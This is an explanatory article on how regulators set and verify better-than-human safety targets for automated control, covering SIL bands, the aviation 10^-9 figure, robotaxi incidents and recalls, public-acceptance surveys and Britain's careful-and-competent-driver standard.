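# Setting and proving a better-than-human safety target for AI in safety-critical control

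## What a performance target for automated control is

Safety-critical control means steering, stopping or regulating a machine or process where a wrong or missing action can kill people. Drivers, pilots and plant operators do this work, and software has been taking over parts of it for decades. Engineers and regulators therefore need a target, which is a rate of harm or failure that the automated system must not exceed. A target applies only to a stated operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the regulator approves the system. A car that is safe enough on a motorway in daylight may be dangerous in a town at night.

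Three ordinary examples show the range of safety-critical control tasks. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres every second, so the driver has to notice the person, decide and brake almost at once. A train driver watches the line for signals, people and obstacles, often for hours in which nothing happens. When something does appear, the train may need more distance to stop than the driver can see ahead, so much of the safety comes from signalling and fences. When an alarm sounds for high pressure in a vessel at a chemical plant, the operator has some minutes to work out whether the reading is real and to cut the feed. If the operator does nothing, a relief valve may still protect the vessel.

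A car driver is in control all the time, while a plant operator acts rarely and only when an alarm sounds, so we should count their failures differently.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of activity during which they were counted. Exposure can be measured in hours, miles, flights or the number of times a system is called on to act, and the choice of unit can change which system looks safer. For example, if a shuttle bus averages 10 mph, a car averages 60 mph, and each has one serious failure per million hours, their hourly failure rates are equal. But the shuttle fails six times as often per mile, with one failure every 10 million miles compared with one every 60 million for the car.

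For a protective task that is idle most of the time, the main measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the operator, or the device replacing the operator, does not respond properly when needed. Failures per hour or per mile don't work well as the first measure for such a task. Because the probability is per demand, comparing it with an hourly failure rate requires knowing how often demands occur.

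The conversion is a multiplication. In Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls, the required probability follows from the demand rate and from the hazard rate that goes with a tolerable risk. With *h* for the hazard rate, *d* for the demand rate and *p* for the probability of failure on demand:

*h* = *d* × *p*

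Suppose a real overpressure occurs once every two years (*d* = 0.5 per year) and the operator fails to deal with it one time in a thousand (*p* = 0.001). The plant then has 0.0005 unhandled overpressures per year, or one every 2,000 years. With 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Now suppose a car has to brake hard for a pedestrian once in every 200 hours of driving, and its driver also fails one time in a thousand. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, nearly ninety times the plant's figure, even though the driver and the operator are equally likely to fail each time they have to act. For the same reason, an hourly failure rate measured on quiet roads does not apply to busy ones.

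The formula treats every demand as a separate chance to fail. Protective hardware often behaves differently, because a broken part stays broken until the next demand reveals the fault. If demands come often, the hazard rate is then the rate at which the part breaks, so engineers work in failures per hour. PR electronics, an instrument maker, puts the dividing line between failures per demand and failures per hour at one demand a year on its reference poster. This division fits errors of judgement badly, because a driver or a program that overlooks one pedestrian may well see the next. Failures per demand therefore remain informative for such tasks even when demands arrive many times a day.

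### Average skill, reliability and assurance

An automated system can perform most of a task better than people do and still cause more deaths. Suppose a car encounters pedestrians 100,000 times. Of these encounters, 99,900 are routine and 100 are unusual, such as when a person is lying in the road or hidden behind a load of glass. Mishandling a routine encounter causes a fright at worst, while mishandling an unusual one kills the pedestrian. A human driver mishandles one in 1,000 routine encounters and one in 20 unusual ones. Software mishandles one in 10,000 routine encounters and one in five unusual ones. The software therefore makes about 30 errors, compared with the human's 105, but kills 20 people instead of five.

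These numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is common wherever serious harm is concentrated in rare situations. An average over all encounters would put the software well ahead (99.97% handled correctly against 99.90%) and hide the only part of the comparison that a safety regulator cares about. A target therefore has to specify the failure it limits, and the count has to cover the situations where that failure happens.

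Making failures very rare also takes a different kind of engineering. Drawing on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a developer cannot get from everyday reliability to critical reliability by trying harder with the same methods. One of their examples is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running, which is too rare for any engineer to have a feel for from experience.

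This makes it hard to know whether a system meets its target, even when it does. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system meets its target. Developers usually provide it through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the wider term "assurance case".) For the braking car, the top claim might be that within its operating domain the car fails to brake for a pedestrian no more than once in some number of demands. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the list of hazards is complete, that the sensors detect people in the permitted light and weather, and that the brakes respond in time. Each claim needs evidence, and the developer must either refute doubts about it, such as the objection that every test dummy stood upright, or openly accept them as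 remaining risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby say a finished case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The first might be a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the second might be 95% confidence, which amounts to expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. They also distinguish what a developer has measured, such as "the car braked for all 1,000 dummies", from the more useful claim the developer would like to make, such as "the car brakes for people". Getting from the measurement to the claim requires a theory of why the tests represent real driving.

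A car can be better than a human driver without anyone having shown that it is. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 independent test demands without failing. A system five times worse has about a 61% chance of the same clean record. A regulator who sees only that record can hardly tell which system produced it, and may hold back the good system or approve the bad one.

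### Targets that do not mention people

Engineers set numerical targets for safety equipment long before anyone proposed replacing a driver's judgement with software, and the established methods do not start from human performance. The most general is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (second edition, 2010).

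The method works on one safety function at a time. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing the feed valve when pressure passes a limit. Analysts estimate how often the hazard would occur without the function and how often it could be tolerated. The gap between the two determines a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a range for how often the function may fail.

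| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The PR electronics poster lists the full set of bands, and the standard's introduction confirms the strict end of the scale. It sets 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest figures anyone may claim for a single safety system. IEC chose these limits because it considered them the best that relatively complex systems, including programmable ones, could achieve at the time, but it left open that simple designs might do better.

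If the pressure vessel's owner will tolerate an unhandled overpressure once in 10,000 years, and an overpressure arises every two years, then *p* must not exceed 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. An operator who fails one time in a thousand fails five times too often, so the plant needs further protection, perhaps an automatic trip. Process plants have their own version of the standard, IEC 61511. In its Indian edition, *Functional safety* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009), the preferred approach is to make the process inherently safe first, then use protective systems where necessary to address the remaining risk.

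This calculation does not require an estimate of how well a person would have done the valve's job. IEC acknowledges that a person can form part of a safety-related system but does not treat human factors in detail. It leaves the committees for each industry to set the level for any particular function.

The figures are also less certain for software than the table suggests. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying or writing it. IEC concedes that nobody can in general put a probability on such systematic failures, but still lets a developer claim the numerical target for a function after meeting all the standard's requirements. A SIL for software therefore mostly reflects how rigorously the software was developed, and only indirectly an observed failure rate.

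IEC is preparing a third edition and registered the new Part 2 for formal approval in May 2026, but the 2010 edition is still the published text. IEC has clarified how the scope of Part 1 covers artificial intelligence and human factors, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. On this evidence, the revision will not set a numerical target for software that replaces a human judgement.

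### The airliner figure

The best-known number in the field comes from aviation and is usually quoted as one catastrophe per billion flight hours, but the binding US rule does not contain it. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for large airliners, requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. A catastrophic condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type.

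The number comes from the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which manufacturers may follow or replace with another acceptable method. It equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ gives 0.09 expected occurrences of any one condition, which fits the verbal definition fairly well.

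FAA also recounts where the figure came from. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, preparing to certify Concorde, put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that 10% of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave those systems an allowance of one in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a collective limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

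10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure is therefore a limit for each condition, and a hundred conditions at the limit would together produce one catastrophe in 10 million hours. The FAA states that its values are not goals for the accident rate. A calculation that meets them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

The derivation started from the rate of severe accidents in aircraft with human crews, one per million hours. The authority then set aside the nine-tenths of accidents that it did not attribute to systems, which left pilots' mistakes outside the allowance. They remain outside it. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assess flight-crew errors numerically, though a designer may count on a pilot's response to a failure if it takes no exceptional skill or strength. This matters for automation because software that took over the pilot's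 judgement would make that judgement part of the system, where each catastrophic failure condition has to meet a limit that no one ever applied to the pilot.

A second difficulty is defining what the target number measures. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software or equipment that failed to meet its specification. They trace the failures to the requirements instead, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The requirement for a pressure trip fits in a sentence, but nobody has written one that settles when a car should slow for a person standing at the kerb, which drivers judge case by case. Software that learns the task from examples makes the method even harder to apply, because engineers have only a limited understanding of how it reaches its decisions.

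When software takes over a person's judgement, its target could come from such tables or from human performance. The tables start with a tolerable risk and a well-defined function. The alternative starts with a reference human, the real or modelled person whose performance serves as the comparison, and a baseline, the rate at which that person has accidents or fails under stated conditions. A regulator can turn the baseline into a target by requiring the software to beat it by some margin. Human drivers and pilots are a natural yardstick because the public already lives with the risk they pose, but people may not accept the same risk from a machine.

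## Deciding whether matching a person is enough

The least demanding target based on human performance is parity, which allows a system to operate once it causes no more harm than the human baseline. In 2017 a German government ethics commission asked for slightly more. According to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the commission would license automated cars only if they were expected to cause less harm than human driving. This requirement is called positive risk balance, and a 1% improvement would satisfy it. People who want more than that give five reasons, which they often fail to separate, though each has its own premises and leads to a different rule.

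### A system built to equal people may be worse

When a regulator approves a system, nobody knows its true failure rate. Engineers have a best estimate and a range around it, and errors in the two directions do not cancel out. Suppose the estimate equals the human baseline but could be wrong by a factor of two, so that the true rate is equally likely to be half the baseline or double it:

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.25

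A system aimed at parity would then cause, on average, 25% more harm than the people it replaced. Its expected harm would match theirs only if the best estimate were 20% below the baseline. The best estimate would have to be 50% below the baseline for the system to be no worse than people even if the pessimistic figure were true.

The range of plausible death rates for a self-driving fleet stays wide for years. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives the US rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate has about a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, and a fleet with twice that rate still has a 9% chance. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each, roughly a hundredth of what a meaningful estimate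 of deaths would take. Mileage has grown since then, but in December 2025 Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company, their employer Waymo, that had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

The baseline can also be wrong. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. If a company compares its cars with people driving on a different type of road, a fourfold advantage can disappear. Koopman and Widen also describe a hypothetical fleet that is 10% safer than the average car only because all its vehicles have automatic emergency braking. A person driving one of those cars would do better than the software, but a comparison with older cars doesn't show this.

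The argument's weakness is that the true rate may just as well be better than the estimate. Requiring a margin keeps good systems off the road along with bad ones, and much of the evidence needed to tell them apart comes from driving on the road. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Limiting the fleet's size eases the problem. Over 10 million miles, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.12 extra deaths, so a regulator can accept a risk of error with a small fleet that would be too great with a national one.

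### One defect in every vehicle

One driver falling asleep does not make other drivers fall asleep, but a single cause can make vehicles that run the same software fail together. Such a common-cause failure can stop or endanger many of them in the same minute.

This happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, began to stop in the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), which reported that the service had more than 1,000 cars in the city. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic police officer as saying that at least 100 were affected. Some passengers were stranded on an expressway. The doors opened, but GDN Online reported that people hesitated to step out into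 heavy traffic. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes waits of several hours and online videos of stationary cars being hit from behind.

Police reported no injuries and blamed a suspected system failure, which had apparently triggered the cars' safety stops. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car in trouble, but Koopman and Widen had warned that designers should also account for the harm that can follow a stop, such as a collision from behind or a blocked emergency vehicle. This harm may grow faster than the number of stalled cars, because a hundred of them can cut off a district from its ambulances, not just close a lane as one car does.

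Shared failures also make a good safety record less informative. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious failure, about one car fails a year, and after ten years the operator knows the rate fairly well. A second fleet has no independent failures but has a hidden defect with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of disabling all the cars at once. Its long-run average is also one failed car per year, yet it has a 99% chance of going ten years without a failure. Koopman and Widen make the same point about forecasts that treat failures as random and independent. A faulty update, a power cut that puts out the traffic signals or an overloaded phone network could each invalidate such forecasts.

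A defender of parity can reply that deaths count the same whether they happen together or separately, so an accurate average already includes fleet-wide failures. Shared software also spreads repairs across the fleet. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, covering two generations of its system, after one of them failed to stop fully at a flooded road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, states that every affected car already had an interim remedy. No authority could correct 3,791 human drivers so quickly. But the remedy mostly restricted the cars' operation. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis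 after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

### Failures in cases people find easy

Even if software makes fewer mistakes than people do, some of its mistakes are ones that people would not make, and these can kill someone who would have survived with a human driver.

Waymo's recalls supply examples. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would in some circumstances stop for a school bus and then move off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA had opened an investigation that October after a media report about one such car, according to Michigan Public (2025). The flood defect was similar in that a car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be impassable, slow down, and keep going. In July 2026 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter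 freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

A human driver who has stopped for a school bus rarely needs to be told to wait until the children have crossed. But people do pass school buses illegally and drive into floods, and a recall notice doesn't show how often people make the same mistakes. These cases are evidence that the AI's pattern of errors differs from people's, but they don't establish whether its error rate is higher.

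The pattern of harm matters because a target for total harm can hide a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises it for an identifiable group. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. For a less extreme example, suppose one group suffers 10 of every 100 deaths, and automation doubles that group's deaths to 20 while cutting everyone else's from 90 to 30. The total falls from 100 to 50, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise the system as 50% safer.

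Many organisations object to such an outcome. The British government asked for evidence on safety principles for automated vehicles in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that many respondents wanted a safety gain for every group of road users and did not think an average gain sufficient. Koopman and Widen add that courts judge the particular act. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone is at fault even after forty years of clean driving, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer because its average record is good.

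A strict ban on new victims would have kept airbags out of cars. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that deploying airbags had killed 320 people by January 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. The periods differ, but the benefit is more than a hundred times the harm, and engineers reduced the harm by redesigning airbags while they remained in use. This is a strong precedent, but airbags endangered people inside the car, who as a group also received the protection. An AI driver may expose a child at a bus stop to a new risk so that passengers somewhere else can be safer.

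### What people say they will accept

Surveys suggest that the public would reject a system that is only as safe as a person, even if a regulator accepted it. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in separate groups and compared the groups' answers, instead of asking each person to rate everything. CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds that the respondents lived in Tianjin and saw risks as deaths per kilometre or per head of population. They marked each risk "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Liu and colleagues then fitted one curve for human-driven cars and another for self-driving cars, each relating the acceptance rate to the logarithm of the risk, and compared the risks that were accepted at the same rate.

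Respondents surveyed by Liu and colleagues would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as current traffic. For the stricter level, which the researchers call broadly acceptable, half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* starts from a world average of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people and puts the tolerable level at about three to five. A hundredfold reduction from the same average would leave fewer than 0.2.

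The hundredfold figure partly reflects how safe the respondents want traffic in general to be. If the fourfold to fivefold gap also holds at that level of acceptance, they would want human drivers to be 20 to 25 times safer than they are, a standard nobody proposes to require for a driving licence. In an interview published as *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the survey's researchers called the results of a single survey "not conclusive".

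Shariff and colleagues looked for the causes of such demands in three American studies with 4,566 participants. The first used 1,745 answers from a national sample. Half the respondents said how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they rode in it, and the others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in an automated car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving highly wanted the car to be safer.

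Respondents in that study could not rate themselves as worse than average, so the second study (896 people) used percentile ranks. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. At all but the lowest levels of safety, people were less willing to ride with the software than with an equally safe person. However, the question illustrated "50% safer" as halving the lifetime risk of death, then asked people to answer with the percentage of drivers outperformed, which is a different quantity.

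The third study is the most useful for a regulator. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants then lowered their rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they required less safety from human taxi drivers but not significantly less from automated cars. Across the whole study, participants required safety at the 79th percentile on average for software and the 68th for a human driver. People's tendency to overrate their own driving therefore cannot fully explain why they want automated cars to be safer, and officials cannot expect to eliminate that demand by correcting the tendency.

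All this polling came before many people had ridden in a driverless car. Shariff and colleagues concede that people's behaviour could differ substantially from their answers about a hypothetical future. Opinion also changes with the news. They cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. The British responses of 2025 include the claim that society forgives people more readily than machines, but those responses are mostly organisations' opinions about the public.

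The surveys are better evidence of how quickly people will adopt a system, and how angrily they may react to a crash, than of how safe it ought to be. The best reason to bind a regulator to the demands people state is consent, since pedestrians cannot opt out of meeting automated cars. But these surveys mainly asked about riding in one, which people can refuse to do without any help from the law. Following stated preferences can also increase harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A health authority that followed that preference would leave nearly twice as many people unprotected.

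### More travel at a lower risk

Total deaths depend on how many miles people travel as well as on the death rate per mile. If driverless travel is cheap and pleasant, people may travel more, and the extra travel can cancel the safety gain. For a system that is 10% safer per mile, this happens when automated travel exceeds the human travel it replaced by about 11%. For a system that is 50% safer, travel would have to double.

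On American roads, more driving has offset most of the safety gained per mile. Based on figures from Scanlon and colleagues, the death rate per mile fell by 64% between 1976 and 2024, but annual deaths fell by only 12%, from 44,525 to 39,345, because Americans drove about two and a half times as far. Population growth explains some of the extra driving, so safer cars did not cause all of it. The size of this effect for automation is still a guess. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research institute RAND, lists changed travel among the factors that determine how many lives automated cars would save.

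This argument is the least suited to a safety target because the extra journeys have value. Some British respondents expected automated vehicles to give disabled people more independence, and licensing offices don't refuse careful new drivers because they add to traffic. The effect on risk also depends on what the new journeys replace. Robotaxi rides add risk if they replace train journeys but reduce it if they replace drunk driving. If total deaths are the concern, a limit or charge on mileage addresses them more directly than a stricter per-mile safety target.

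### The cost of waiting

While the release of automated cars is delayed, people keep driving and causing fatal crashes. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how the timing of release affects road deaths over decades. They compared a policy that releases automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They ran their model under 500 combinations of assumptions about how fast the technology improves, how quickly people adopt it and how the safety of ordinary cars changes.

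In the long term, waiting for safer autonomous cars did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions RAND tried. In the short term, releasing the cars early saved more lives under "nearly all" of those conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In RAND's example, cars introduced in 2020 at 10% safer than human drivers, and improving to about 90% safer by 2035, save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Cars held back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, save 580,000.

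The result depends on the cars improving with use. Kalra and Groves assumed that more miles on more kinds of road would improve the software sooner, so early release brought both immediate safety and faster progress. A road-safety official quoted by Medical Xpress (2017) called the analysis "deeply speculative" because there was no agreed way to compare automated cars with human drivers. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the report. Kalra and Groves modelled a choice between releasing cars to the public and holding them back, but the actual choice has turned out less stark. Scanlon and colleagues describe current driverless deployments as mainly commercial fleets, whose owners can gather miles in a few cities and withdraw the cars if something goes wrong.

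A smaller calculation shows that the core of the argument holds despite these doubts. Suppose there are 40,000 road deaths a year, close to the American figure, and automated systems drive 10% of the miles. If those miles carry average risk, human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year on them. A system 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and one 50% safer would save 2,000. Suppose also that the first system is ready today and the second will be ready in five years.

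| Policy | Lives saved in 10 years | Lives saved in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five years, then use the 50% system | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Start now at 10%, change to the 50% system after five years | 12,000 | 42,000 |
| Start now at 10%, but the 50% system arrives two years late | 8,800 | 38,800 |
| Start now at 10%; a backlash stops all automation after one year, and the 50% system starts 20 years later | 400 | 8,400 |

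If early deployment doesn't change when the better system arrives, waiting leads to 2,000 more deaths. Waiting can save lives overall only if starting early would delay or prevent the better system. Each year spent with the 10% system when the 50% system could have been running adds 1,600 deaths, so a delay of 15 months cancels the 2,000 lives saved by starting early. If early experience instead brings the better system forward by a year, it saves another 1,600 lives.

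Kalra and Groves considered the risk of a backlash. Groves warned in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* that an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years", and Kalra thought the right time for release was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the example, a 6% chance of the 20-year stoppage is enough to cancel the expected benefit of starting early, if waiting would avoid the stoppage altogether. That is doubtful, because on the same miles the 10% system would kill 3,600 people a year and the 50% system would still kill 2,000. The case for waiting therefore depends on some reason to think the public would forgive 2,000 deaths a year but not 3,600.

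The example also depends on the early system being 10% safer than people. If it were 30% more dangerous, it would cause 1,200 more deaths a year, three times the number the regulator had hoped to prevent. A one-in-four chance of such a mistake would cancel the expected gain.

### A stricter standard, a margin or better evidence

The argument from uncertainty supports a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. A regulator who knew that a system was 10% safer than people would have no reason, on this argument, to require it to be 50% safer. The size of the margin is part of setting the numerical target, and choosing it needs care because holding back a system that really is 10% safer would lead to 400 more deaths a year in the example above.

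Common-cause failure mainly calls for stronger evidence. Halving the average rate from parity would not have shown whether a fleet in Wuhan could stall all at once. Developers need to test for and analyze shared causes, and a regulator may reasonably set a separate limit on how many vehicles can fail at once, because the harm can grow faster than the number of vehicles.

Harm to people who would have been safe under human control justifies a higher true standard, because people could still object to it even if the total harm were known exactly. It justifies setting a standard for each exposed group, such as pedestrians or children near school buses, in addition to one for everybody together. Airbags are a reason to let a regulator make exceptions when the harm to a group is small, the overall benefit is large and engineers are already reducing the harm. Increased travel supports a stricter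 rate per mile only where the aim is to cut total deaths and nobody is willing to limit travel.

The public demands measured so far do not establish any of these. But they make published evidence more valuable, and they justify extra caution at launch to the extent that caution would prevent a backlash.

The more harm people cause now, the more weight the harm from waiting deserves. Human drivers cause enormous harm on the roads. But if the operator of a pressure vessel fails to handle one overpressure in 2,000 years, software half as likely to fail would prevent only about one such event across 800 plants in five years. Waiting for better evidence would do little harm there, and a single defect shared by all 800 plants could easily do more.

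## Choosing which human to compare with

A regulator that requires software to be safer than a human driver has to choose the reference human before anyone can measure a baseline. The requirement is very different if the reference is everybody on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, than if it is a driving instructor.

### Five possible reference humans

| Reference human | What it includes | What it excludes |
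|---|---|---|
| Average operator | All operation as it really happens, including by beginners and by people who are drunk, tired or distracted | Nothing |
| Careful and competent operator | People who have the skill the task needs and use it consistently | Impairment, inattention, recklessness and lack of skill |
| Unimpaired and attentive operator | Anyone sober, awake and watching, whatever their skill or temper | Drink, drugs, fatigue and distraction |
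| Trained professional | People who have passed a stricter selection or course, such as driving instructors and airline pilots | Amateurs |
| Best available operator | The safest few per cent of people, or a good operator with the best current equipment | Almost everyone |

The average is the easiest of the five to estimate from accident records. It is also a less demanding target than it sounds. A small amount of very dangerous driving raises the average crash rate, so most driving can be safer than average.

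The careful and competent driver began as a legal standard. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what a court would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single overtaking manoeuvre without knowing how often careful and competent people crash. But anyone who wants to derive a baseline crash rate from it has to decide which real drivers count as careful and competent.

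It is easier to establish whether a driver was sober and watching the road, but a sober, alert driver can still overtake on a blind bend. Professional training doesn't rule out impairment either, since a skilled taxi driver may be exhausted at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

The best drivers are hard to identify from their records. If every driver had the same 5% chance of a crash each year, about 60% would by luck have a clean record after ten years. A regulator who wanted to compare software with the safest 5% of drivers would have to find them by testing how they drive.

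In some other fields, the possible human benchmarks differ less. Airlines and nuclear plants select, train and medically examine their operators, so the average operator there is already a trained professional. It may be harder to decide how many people to include in the comparison. An airliner normally has two pilots who check each other's work, so software that only matches a lone pilot could be worse than the crew it replaces.

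### How impaired driving changes the comparison

Suppose people drive 5% of all miles while impaired, and crash ten times as often on those miles as on the rest. These figures are hypothetical. If the unimpaired crash rate is 1, the average rate is:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

A system that is 20% safer than the average driver has 0.8 × 1.45 = 1.16 times the crash rate of an unimpaired driver. Its manufacturer can truthfully say that it is safer than the average driver, but it would have to be 31% safer than average to match an unimpaired one.

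Whether the 20% system prevents crashes depends on whose driving it replaces. If it replaces a cross-section of all driving, crashes on those miles fall by 20%. If only unimpaired people switch to it, crashes rise by 16%. The number of crashes stays the same if about 1.8% of the miles it replaces would have been driven by impaired people. A robotaxi company that mostly picked people up from bars at closing time could therefore save lives with a system that would increase the risk to a sober commuter and to pedestrians on the commuter's route.

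In this example, software that matches the unimpaired driver does not raise the crash rate per mile, no matter who switches to it, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter comparison. However, the stricter comparison also keeps the 20% system off the road, even where that system would have replaced enough drunk driving to reduce crashes.

### How Britain chose the careful and competent driver

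In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes in the law, published the joint report of a four-year review of automated vehicles. The Department for Transport, in a consultation it opened in June 2026, lists the three standards they had considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
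- overall, safer than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about anything more specific. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a standard. When the government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver as that standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could drive that well or that the standard would reduce collisions.

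The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim is a form of positive risk balance, which compares road safety with what it would have been otherwise. If careful and competent drivers crash at the same rate as unimpaired drivers, a system that matched them would meet the first aim. But it would fail the second if it replaced only unimpaired driving, because the roads would be no safer.

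The Act allows a safety standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport chose equivalence as a minimum in its draft statement and set out ten principles. Most describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code (Britain's official rules for road users), stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, be predictable, and deal safely with other road users and the emergency services. It should also drive itself only within the limits of its design. Under the sixth principle, safety should improve for all, with no "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which limits risk transfer but doesn't forbid it.

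The tenth principle, that developers should design for the territory, comes closest to defining the reference human. When a developer compares a vehicle with human drivers or uses data from them, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

The principle leaves the developer to decide whether to exclude whole drivers or only some of their driving. For someone who drives drunk only on Saturday nights, the developer could remove all of that person's data or just the Saturday nights. Excluding everyone who ever speeds might leave an unusually cautious minority, while excluding only the miles driven above the limit would keep most people in. The principle also doesn't filter for skill, so a nervous beginner who obeys every rule would still count, although few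 people would call that driver competent.

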